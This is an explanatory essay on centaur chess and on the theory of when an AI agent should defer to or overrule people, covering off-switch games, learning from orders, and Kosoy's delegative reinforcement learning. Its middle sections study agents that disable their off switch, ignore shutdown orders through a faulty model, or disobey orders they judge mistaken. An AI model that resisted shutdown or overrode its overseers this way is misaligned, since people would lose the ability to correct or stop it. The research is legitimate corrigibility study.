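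Average error is probably a better measure of playing strength than move-matching, which counts an equally good alternative and a disastrous blunder as the same miss. A team that compares several engines and plays the moves they agree on might match Stockfish more often without making fewer serious mistakes. But the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, longer than freestyle players had, and extra time reduces errors. The study therefore gives some evidence of a human advantage, but only on one of its two measures.

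Regan chose Stockfish partly to correct a bias in his earlier study, which had used Rybka 3 to judge teams that were often using older versions of Rybka. Stockfish spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, less time than the players did. Regan argues that a weaker judge can still measure the overall quality of play, much as a net can compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most of them slip through. A more serious problem for studying human judgment is that "freestyle" included engines playing alone, which were about half of the entrants in the sixth qualifier.

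### The later freestyle events

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 separated the two kinds of player more clearly. It had 30 participants, who could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had met engines in 96 games, with these results:

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
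| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

White has a small advantage in chess because it moves first, and the centaurs had White more often. Giving both colours equal weight lowers their score to about 54%, which corresponds to a lead of around 30 rating points. If the two sides were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in eight such samples.

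Nickel concludes that centaurs gained mostly by exploiting an advantage from the opening. All of their net gain came against engines other than Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful machines. Cryptic won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22.

Human involvement also had drawbacks. People took time to operate the programs, while an engine on its own could use every second, including its opponent's thinking time. People also entered wrong moves and misread evaluations. In one game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack, but his engines rated the key move as no better than a draw, and he chose a quieter line. His opponent was running another engine, Komodo, which found the winning move while Günes was still thinking. In tests afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find it and Houdini took 80 minutes. Comparing engines can help a person only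 if they consult the right one in time.

By 2017, the advantage seems to have shifted toward engines. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament on the same server, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur came third. One tournament isn't conclusive, and neither was ZackS's victory, but the result fits what happened in correspondence chess, where centaurs stopped being able to beat each other.

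### How correspondence chess ran out of wins

A world championship final in correspondence chess usually has 17 players who all play each other, so each plays 16 games. The winners' margins have shrunk:

| Final | Years | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |

The last three rows come from ICCF's own results, including *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists three players as sharing the 31st title.

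Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship on a tie-break after tying with three others on 9 points. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found that he hadn't outplayed his opponent in either of his two wins. One opponent blundered, apparently by entering the wrong move. If that game had been a draw, Edwards would have finished half a point behind the other three. The other opponent, Steffen Bock, seems to have forfeited nearly all his games in sound positions.

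Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws, and Bock lost 13 of the other 17. The 120 games that did not involve him had four decisive results, and The Spectator counts only one of these as an ordinary win. Results at lower levels are fairly similar. In a US Chess forum discussion of the final, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player recalls a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

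The 33rd final began in late 2022. Uski (2023) noted in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer chess forum, that players had drawn all 55 games finished by 27 November 2023. A month later there were nine wins, but only because the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov had died and his opponents received the points. In ICCF's *WS/MN/B/74*, a 13-player event that began in January 2024, 61 of the 78 games were over by July. The players from sixth place down had drawn all but one of their finished games.

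The ICCF also holds events in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, making prepared openings much less useful. The most recent ICCF Chess960 world cup took five years, and Iurii Koshmak won the final, which ended on 9 June 2026, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

### What the champion says he did

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) denies that the best computer simply won. His two servers could together examine nearly 100 million positions a second, but he says he never let them choose his moves.

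Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a piece. He had written a book about a particular bishop sacrifice and suspected the sacrifice would work a few moves later. Engine analysis starting from the position after the sacrifice confirmed that White was winning. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, soon reached the same position in another game and did not play the move.

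In this case the human supplied an idea and the machine checked it. Edwards could get the engine to change its assessment before he risked anything, so he did not have to trust his own judgment over the engine's. That is a much safer way to disagree with a stronger system than overruling it without this check.

His longest game in the world championship final, against Sergey Osipov, lasted 119 moves. Edwards wanted to gradually force one of Black's pawns forward until Black's position became too weak to defend. For long stretches, the engine gave more than a dozen moves the same score, even though he often let it run for five days or more on a single move. He chose among these moves according to his plan. If the engine's scores were right, he lost nothing by doing this, and if the engine had missed something beyond the depth it had searched, he might gain an advantage.

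After 71 moves, the pawn had gone only part of the way. A game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and Edwards thought the next step would take longer than that. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win it.

Edwards is less confident about the future in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), an article for computer chess researchers. He writes that "everything has changed" since engines began to use neural networks to evaluate positions. His examples of wins through human ideas come from before that change. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, as in his game against Osipov, which he didn't win.

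### Contributor or liability?

The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), argues that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" and that humans were always going to become a net liability as engines improved. He estimates that the era lasted at most a year in Go, because programs went so quickly from beating one champion to far surpassing them all.

The freestyle results fit this fairly well. Centaurs had a clear lead in some events in 2007, a small and uncertain one in 2014, and none at the top in 2017. But calling the person a "liability" means the team would do better without them, which is a stronger claim than "no longer useful". The recent correspondence games can't show that, because every finalist is a human with an engine, and nobody enters an engine alone as a comparison.

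Draws make the question even harder to answer. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a player good enough to avoid losing gets the same result as a much better one. Suppose 97% of games are drawn and a centaur wins 2% and loses 1%. It wins twice as often as it loses, but its average score is only 50.5%. It would take about 1,200 games to distinguish that from 50%. Each player in a world championship final plays 16 games, and this centaur would draw all of them about 61% of the time. A player who merely copied the engine's first choice might have the same record.

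Edwards thinks the draws result from hard human work on both sides, and he challenges anyone who claims they could draw using Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. Someone who agrees with Gwern can answer that two strong engines would also draw. The results alone aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Players' accounts don't settle the question either, because they tend to describe the games in which the players made a difference. Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth PAL/CSS event, published *Freestyle report + annotated games* under the name Alkelele. He chose five games that mainly illustrated where the "human touch" was crucial. A fair assessment would also count the games in which it made things worse.

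Edwards himself gives some evidence that machines matter more than their operators. He attributes the Russian team's poor result in a recent Correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. If human skill were decisive, worse hardware should not have hurt some of the world's most successful correspondence players so much.

Still, a machine can be stronger overall without being better at every part of the game. Someone who improves one move in a thousand and otherwise leaves the engine alone could be useful. Researchers could test this by having a centaur play an unattended computer with the same engine and hardware, starting from unbalanced positions and with each playing both sides. The organisers of the main engine championship already use unbalanced openings, because nearly all the games would otherwise be drawn.

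### What carries over from chess

The rules of chess, like those of Go, define success exactly, so a human playing with an engine can disagree with it about how to win but not about what counts as winning. Even if people could no longer add anything to chess engines, an agent might still need a surgeon or a patient to tell it which outcome they want.

A lost game also does no lasting harm, so players can try risky methods of working with their engines and improve them after losses. A person learning when to overrule a surgical robot could not experiment this way on patients.

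In chess, the human and the machine both see the whole board, so the human rarely has information that the machine lacks. The exception is knowledge of the opponent. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had once handled it inaccurately. Doctors and many other experts more often have information that a machine lacks, so they could stay useful for longer than chess players.

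A commenter on Gwern's argument objected that nobody should generalise so easily from a game with complete information and limited options. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had done so when chess seemed to show that people would have a lasting role beside machines. That is a fair criticism of them, but it is no safer to generalise from chess that people won't have such a role.

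Chess gives clear reason for caution about Kasparov's Law, because the "better process" that beat stronger machines in 2005 relied on people finding and correcting weaknesses that engines later mostly lost. Humans kept the final say over each move, but it helped on fewer moves as engines improved. In wider experiments on people working with AI, the results also depended on whether the person was the stronger partner. A machine that must decide for itself whether to accept a person's order faces a harder problem than a chess player who can simply accept the engine's move, because the machine may be wrong about what the person wants.

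## Should an agent ever overrule the person it serves?

An agent that acts for itself can easily ignore its advisor, and sometimes it should. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) point out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. To tell such cases apart, the agent has to compare its own chance of being wrong with the person's.

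### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. An agent whose only aim is to benefit a person is considering an action, but it is uncertain of the action's value to that person, U. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which gives the person U; switch itself off, which gives the person 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

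Suppose an agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always knows whether the action is good, waiting for the person to decide yields 6 on average, because the person stops every bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who never errs is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

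Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting yields more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the agent learns more and becomes 90% sure that the action is good, acting yields 8 and waiting yields 9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should wait only for someone less likely to err than it is, just as when it defers on questions of fact. If the agent keeps learning while the person keeps making errors at the same rate, the agent will eventually stop waiting.

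Unequal stakes can preserve the incentive to defer for much longer. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting yields 4.9 on average, while waiting for a person who errs with probability e yields 9.9 − 14.9e. An agent that is 99% sure the action is good should therefore still wait for a person who errs up to a third of the time.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake:

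P(person allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means a less reliable person, the reverse of its role in Jeon and colleagues' choice formula. At β = 5, the person wrongly stops 45% of actions worth 1, 12% of those worth 10 and almost none worth 50. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · (average slope of the person's approval) − |μ| · P(person overrides the agent's best guess)

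The slope measures how strongly approval rises with the action's value. If approval had nothing to do with value, the slope would be zero, and a person who stopped 30% of actions worth 2 on average would reduce the average value by 0.6 per action, as random power cuts would. As the agent becomes more certain, σ and the first term shrink, leaving mainly the loss from interference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

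Designers could try to preserve the incentive by making the agent doubt its estimates more than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The incentive can also be fragile when the agent is already confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that can book a hotel for Alice immediately or ask her first. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking immediately yields 40 on average and asking first yields 40.5. That advantage disappears if the assistant mishears her answer slightly more than 1% of the time. Neth adds that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. Hadfield-Menell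 and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can learn about the person's wishes elsewhere, it may have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Inferring what an order was meant to achieve

In the off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants is given. Milli and colleagues instead study an agent that uses a person's orders to learn what the person wants, and may disobey those orders.

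For example, a robot hands a surgeon either silk or nylon thread. The surgeon always prefers the same one but asks for the wrong one 20% of the time, and the robot starts with no idea which one the surgeon prefers. After eight requests for silk and two for nylon, the odds that the surgeon prefers silk are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If the next request is for nylon, those odds fall only to 1,024 to 1. A robot that hands over silk anyway will almost always be right, while one that follows every order will be right 80% of the time.

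In the general model, an action's value is a weighted sum of its features:

value of a = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The person knows the weights θ and the agent doesn't. In each round, the person orders an action, choosing better ones more often, and the agent then decides what to do. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible agent never does worse on average than one that always obeys, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when another action has a higher expected value. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. As the agent's estimate of the weights approaches the truth, it ends up following only optimal orders.

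In the paper's simulations, with ten actions and ten features, the agent gained more reward than an obedient one and obeyed less as it learned. When people were less reliable, the agent had more room to improve on their orders, but it learned more slowly because those orders were less informative.

The theorem assumes that the agent has the right model of the person. The analysis of learning from orders also assumes that rounds don't affect one another, so wrongly disobeying an order can reduce only that round's reward and can't lead into a trap.

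### Orders the agent cannot explain

The same ten requests could have come from a surgeon who never makes mistakes. Suppose the surgeon wants nylon for infected wounds, and a fifth of the wounds are infected. If the robot's model doesn't include infection, the robot will treat every request for nylon as a slip and hand over silk. It will be wrong for every infected wound, while an obedient robot would always hand over what the surgeon wanted.

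In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than obedient ones. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still eventually reached the largest possible advantage. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

An order that makes no sense to an agent can be a sign that its model is missing a feature. Suppose a robot's model compares threads only by strength, and the surgeon asks for the one of middle strength from a set of three. If more strength is better, the strongest thread is best, and if less is better, the weakest is. No weight on strength makes the middle one the best choice, so the robot would disobey even the surgeon's first order.

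Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The agent obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. The test uses an agent that has no prior beliefs about the feature weights and picks whichever weights make the orders most likely. If its model has the right features, such an agent should nearly always obey a first order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

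The test can't detect every error. It would miss the one in the silk and nylon case, because a simple preference explains each order on its own. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worse example, in which an agent fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one. The agent sees the person repeatedly order what looks like a single action, predicts those orders perfectly and passes the test. Then it takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

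### An agent that is sure and wrong

Carey's broader objection is that people need an off switch most when something in the agent has gone wrong, and the same fault may remove its reason to obey. In his main example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward, and the agent gives no weight to this possibility. Independently, there is a 50% chance that one of the agent's actions would be disastrous. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the agent takes that action even if the person orders a shutdown, because it expects to do better by continuing. The result is a loss of 50. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, and the most anyone can gain in the game is 2.

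One possible remedy is to make the agent uncertain about more things. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Carey argues that reasoning about every goal and every fact that might matter is computationally intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, and an agent can be wrong about something it never considered.

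Another option is a rule that the agent must stop when told to, whatever it has inferred. In Carey's game, hard-coding this rule raises the best average result to 0.9. The person orders a safe action, which yields a gain of 1 if the agent is working. If the agent is faulty, the person shuts it down without loss.

The rule fails if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the person can stop it. Rewarding shutdown makes the agent shut itself down even when it is working properly. Compensating the agent for exactly what it expects to lose by stopping works if avoiding the off switch leaves the agent worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit. Carey instead recommends adding a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and giving the agent a reason to keep it. He leaves open how to build such an agent.

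Requiring an agent always to stop when told sacrifices less than requiring complete obedience, since the agent can still question other orders. But stopping can do harm. A surgical robot told to stop while holding a bleeding artery closed may need to hand over to a person before it lets go.

The agent could also give advice and leave the action to the person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what this can add when each side knows something the other doesn't. A person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The agent knows only whether the code for the job is old or new. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

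| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits and says nothing about the code, the person's best choice is to let the code run only on version 2, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent with private information can have good reason not to wait, even when the person is perfectly rational. But if the agent can tell the person which code it has, the person can run only the two combinations that work, which raises the average to 2 and makes advising the best of the three options in this example.

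The result depends on whether the agent can communicate everything relevant. Garber and colleagues prove that the best agent can defer less often when communication is limited than when there is none, and that giving the person more information can also make it defer less often. They also assume that the person uses the advice perfectly, which the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did not do.

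### When should a person hand over the decision?

People who misuse good advice might do better to let the agent decide. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow AI advice least when it would help most. He argues that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

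That commitment is riskier if the agent's values differ from the person's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) asks when a person should accept that risk. It considers the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the opportunities it can find or use.

In their examples, Alice can open a box and receive whatever payoff is inside, or leave it closed and receive nothing. Bob could decide for her. He has better information, because he can rule out one of the payoffs the box might contain. In the first example, he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. In the second, he values a payoff by its square root, keeping the minus sign for losses, so a loss of 400 counts as −20. Alice's average results are:

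| Possible payoffs | Alice decides | Bob decides, with Alice's values | Bob decides, with his own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100, 225 | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

Bob's information would help Alice in both cases if he shared her values. Because he doesn't, she would lose a little by letting him decide in the first case, but in the second she would still keep part of a large gain. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hand over the second decision even if Bob charges $50. That appears to be a mistake, because after paying the fee she would end up about $27 worse off on average than if she left the box closed.

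Access to more options can also outweigh imperfect alignment. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes and averages 0.67 per decision. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also choose from two better boxes, and he averages 1.90. Alice would gain by letting Bob choose for her as long as he charged her less than 1.23 each time. But an agent's extra options can also harm the person it serves. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into high-stakes situations that people would never have faced.

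These examples cover particular kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that for Alice to hand Bob every possible decision, she would have to agree with his preferences once she knew his beliefs and values. Otherwise, he would choose worse than she would on at least one possible decision. Someone could therefore reasonably let an agent choose stitches but not let it decide whether to operate.

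### The rule OpenAI has adopted

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), the company asks models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The model may also use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want.

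The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds the principle that a model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A model can therefore interpret an order in light of the order's purpose, but inferring what people really want doesn't entitle it to resist being stopped.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples because several considerations already support their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be a surgeon's request for nylon sutures that looks like a mistake but is a response to an infection the surgeon has noticed.

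## Can an agent become optimal by asking an advisor which actions are safe?

An agent deciding whether to overrule a person has to know how reliable each of them is about what is best. It needs much less from the person if they only have to help it avoid traps. A surgeon may work slowly and choose clumsy stitches but never cut the wrong artery. An agent that knew which actions such a surgeon might take could search among them for the best one. Kosoy proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can get close to the best possible policy this way, even if the advisor performs badly.

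### Why an agent cannot learn safely alone

Kosoy's two worlds look the same before the agent acts. In one, action *b* leads to a trap with no reward, and in the other, action *a* does.

Suppose the agent's first action is *b* with probability p. It loses nearly all of the possible return with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. One of these probabilities must be at least 0.5, so the agent's regret in that world is about 0.5 or more, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. More time doesn't help, because the loss depends only on the first action.

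Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. They classify approaches to the problem by what each assumes. Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it from time to time. Some give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of actions that cause catastrophes. The least common approach is to let the agent ask for help.

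Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a method that Kosoy's agent also uses. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, according to its probability, and acts on it for a while. Their limit on the agent's regret requires that mistakes be recoverable, an assumption they call "unavoidable".

A less demanding aim is asymptotic optimality, which *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) uses to mean eventually doing as well as anyone could from wherever the agent has ended up. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that pursuing this aim is dangerous. Roughly speaking, if an agent is sure to achieve it in every world a computer could simulate, then in any of those worlds that doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, the agent will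 eventually either cause its own destruction or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof uses the fact that, however often a plan has failed, the agent's experience can't rule out a world where one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must keep trying every plan, including the deadly ones. If a plan destroys the agent in 1% of attempts, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

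An agent can also decide that further experiments aren't worth it, but it may then miss something good. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. It now estimates a chance of about 1% that the action will ever give 1. Another try is worth at most about 0.455 on average, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would give 1 from step 101 onwards.

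### What one observed choice reveals

An advisor who avoids traps and knows which of Kosoy's two worlds the agent is in can reveal this with a single action. The advisor takes whichever of *a* and *b* doesn't lead to the trap. If the agent lets the advisor act once and sees *a*, it can rule out the world where *a* leads to the trap and take *a* itself from then on. The agent loses no reward by deferring, because the advisor's action earns the full reward.

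Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. Delegating is one of the agent's actions, written ⊥. The advisor only has to act when asked, and doesn't have to explain the choice, rate the agent's work or watch the agent at other times.

This arrangement is meant to give the agent knowledge that people have but can't easily write down. A person who can already do a task knows how to avoid its traps. Kosoy notes that this knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, so it may be easier for an agent to learn it from a person's actions than for engineers to turn it into a list of rules.

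In Kosoy's setting, the agent delegates to learn about which actions are safe. The advisor may well choose a worse action than the agent would have, but the agent still benefits from what it learns. By contrast, when a machine sends difficult X-rays to a doctor, the benefit depends on the doctor being more likely to be right about those X-rays.

### Which advisors are good enough

Kosoy models the world as a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states and actions, and each state has a reward between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. Let V(s, γ) be the highest return that any policy can achieve from state s. The highest return after first taking action a is then

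Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ) · R(s) + γ · (average of V(t, γ) over the possible next states t)

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, anything that affects only a limited number of steps stops mattering. In that limit, an action is safe if no other action in the same state has a higher Q, and otherwise it enters a trap.

If an action wastes five steps that would each have earned a reward of 1, the loss is about 5 × (1 − γ), which is 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.9999. The loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the action is safe. If another action leaves the agent earning 0.8 at every later step when it could have earned 0.9, the loss stays close to 0.1 however near γ is to 1. That action enters a trap, even though no disaster has occurred. An action that causes a permanent disaster once in a thousand times also enters a trap if a risk-free alternative is otherwise as good.

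An advisor is ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

- The advisor takes only safe actions.
- At least one action is optimal for long-term planning and has a probability of more than ε of being the advisor's choice.

These conditions require the advisor to avoid traps without fail, but require very little else. If ε is 0.01, a surgeon who picks the best next move 2% of the time and otherwise wastes time without doing harm is sane, while a brilliant surgeon who makes a needlessly fatal cut once in ten thousand operations is not. It is doubtful that any real person is sane in this sense, but the theorem needs the condition because the agent treats everything the advisor might do as safe.

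### How the agent decides when to delegate

The agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes a world and an advisor by specifying where every action leads and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The advisor in each hypothesis must be sane for the world in that hypothesis, which is why the agent can learn about the world from the advisor's choices. In the two-world example, one hypothesis combines "*b* enters the trap" with "the advisor takes *a*", and the other combines "*a* enters the trap" with "the advisor takes *b*".

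The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it picks one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, it finds an action that is optimal under that hypothesis and that the advisor in the hypothesis takes with a probability above ε.
3. It checks this action against all the surviving hypotheses. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
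4. It updates the probabilities using the state that follows and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

When the agent discards the hypothesis it is following partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegates whenever no action passes.

An action passes the check if the advisor might take it under every surviving hypothesis. This keeps the agent safe as long as the true hypothesis survives, because the real advisor might then take any action that passes, and the real advisor takes only safe actions. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action, although Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking only actions that it has already seen the advisor take in the same state.

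If the agent never discarded unlikely hypotheses, it might keep delegating because of a possibility with odds of one in a billion. But each time it discards a hypothesis, there is a chance of at most η that it discards the true one. With N hypotheses, it can discard at most N − 1 because one must remain, so the total risk is at most η(N − 1). For ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the risk is at most 0.9%.

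The agent delegates less and less because each delegation teaches it something. Suppose the advisor often takes the planned action under the hypothesis that the agent is following, but never takes it under another surviving hypothesis. Seeing what the advisor does helps to tell the two apart. Both have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them, so the expected reduction in uncertainty can't be smaller than a certain amount. The uncertainty starts at ln N and can't fall below zero. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the truth, this gives

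expected number of delegations ≤ ln N / (η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)))

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the agent delegates at most about 6,060 times on average, no matter how long it runs.

### How regret and delegations shrink

Kosoy's limit on the agent's regret is the sum of four possible losses, each multiplied by a constant:

| Cause of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN |
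| Ending an interval in a poor but recoverable position | t / T |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ) · T · ln N / η) |
| Delegating | (1 − γ) · T · ln N · (1/ε + A) / η² |

Here A is the number of actions, and t is roughly the most reward the agent can lose from a single recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses.

The designer chooses η and T, and neither choice is free. A lower η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but it then delegates more often. With longer intervals, the agent changes plans less often but spends more time on each wrong plan. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four losses shrink at the same rate. The result is

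regret ≤ C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where C is a fixed constant and Ξ depends on the hypotheses, the actions and the advisor. Regret here is relative to the best possible policy, not to the advisor. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). So as the agent plans further ahead, its average loss per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it needs the advisor.

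The table shows these rates without constants. The second column, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter to the agent.

| Discount factor γ | Steps that matter | Regret | Delegations | Share of steps delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.99999999 | 100 million | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001% |

A task that is 10,000 times as long needs only ten times as many delegations, and the average loss per step is ten times smaller. The total loss still grows from about 1,000 units of reward to about a million, but much more slowly than the length of the task.

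Plaut and colleagues know of only one other earlier result that uses outside help to limit regret in worlds with traps. That result, by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, also assumes a finite number of states.

### How the agent overtakes a careless advisor

Suppose ten rooms give rewards of 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. Every room has the same ten levers, each leading to a different one of the ten rooms, so no choice is permanent. An advisor who pulls levers at random earns 0.45 per step on average. Yet this advisor is sane for any ε below 0.1, because every lever is safe and the advisor pulls the best one a tenth of the time.

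An agent that always delegated would also earn 0.45, however long it ran. Kosoy uses a similar case to show that constant delegation isn't necessarily a good policy, even with a sane advisor. The average for Kosoy's agent approaches 0.9. It knows what each room is worth and can see where each lever leads, so it can find the best lever and keep pulling it.

The agent wouldn't need the advisor if it knew that all ten levers were safe. Suppose there is also an eleventh lever that destroys the machine, and the agent doesn't know which lever does what. The advisor knows which one is fatal and picks at random among the other ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent picks a new hypothesis at every step.

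Whichever hypothesis the agent picks, the best lever under it is one the advisor hasn't pulled yet. That lever is fatal under some other surviving hypothesis, so the agent delegates. It keeps delegating until the advisor happens to pull the lever to the 0.9 room, which takes ten delegations on average. That lever is then both safe and best under every surviving hypothesis, and the agent pulls it from then on. The agent loses an average of 10 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 4.5 units of reward while it waits. Over 10,000 steps, it earns just under 0.9 per step, about twice as much as the advisor, and never pulls the fatal lever.

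The agent learns from the advisor which levers are safe, and from the rewards which safe lever is best. A clone of this advisor could not identify the best lever, because the advisor pulls all ten safe levers equally often. Lowering the clone's temperature would not make it favor any of them, so a perfect clone would earn 0.45 at any temperature.

The agent can also outperform the advisor's best performance. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each one the advisor has a 10% chance of taking the best action, independently of the others. The advisor will get the whole task right about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody is likely ever to see a perfect demonstration. The agent can still perform all ten best actions in a row once it knows that the best action at each step is among those the advisor might take. Kosoy's agent could succeed even if the advisor usually made the same mistake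 at each step, because the best action doesn't have to be the advisor's most common one. Averaging the advisor's actions wouldn't work in that case, because averaging only removes scattered errors.

### How long the agent may need

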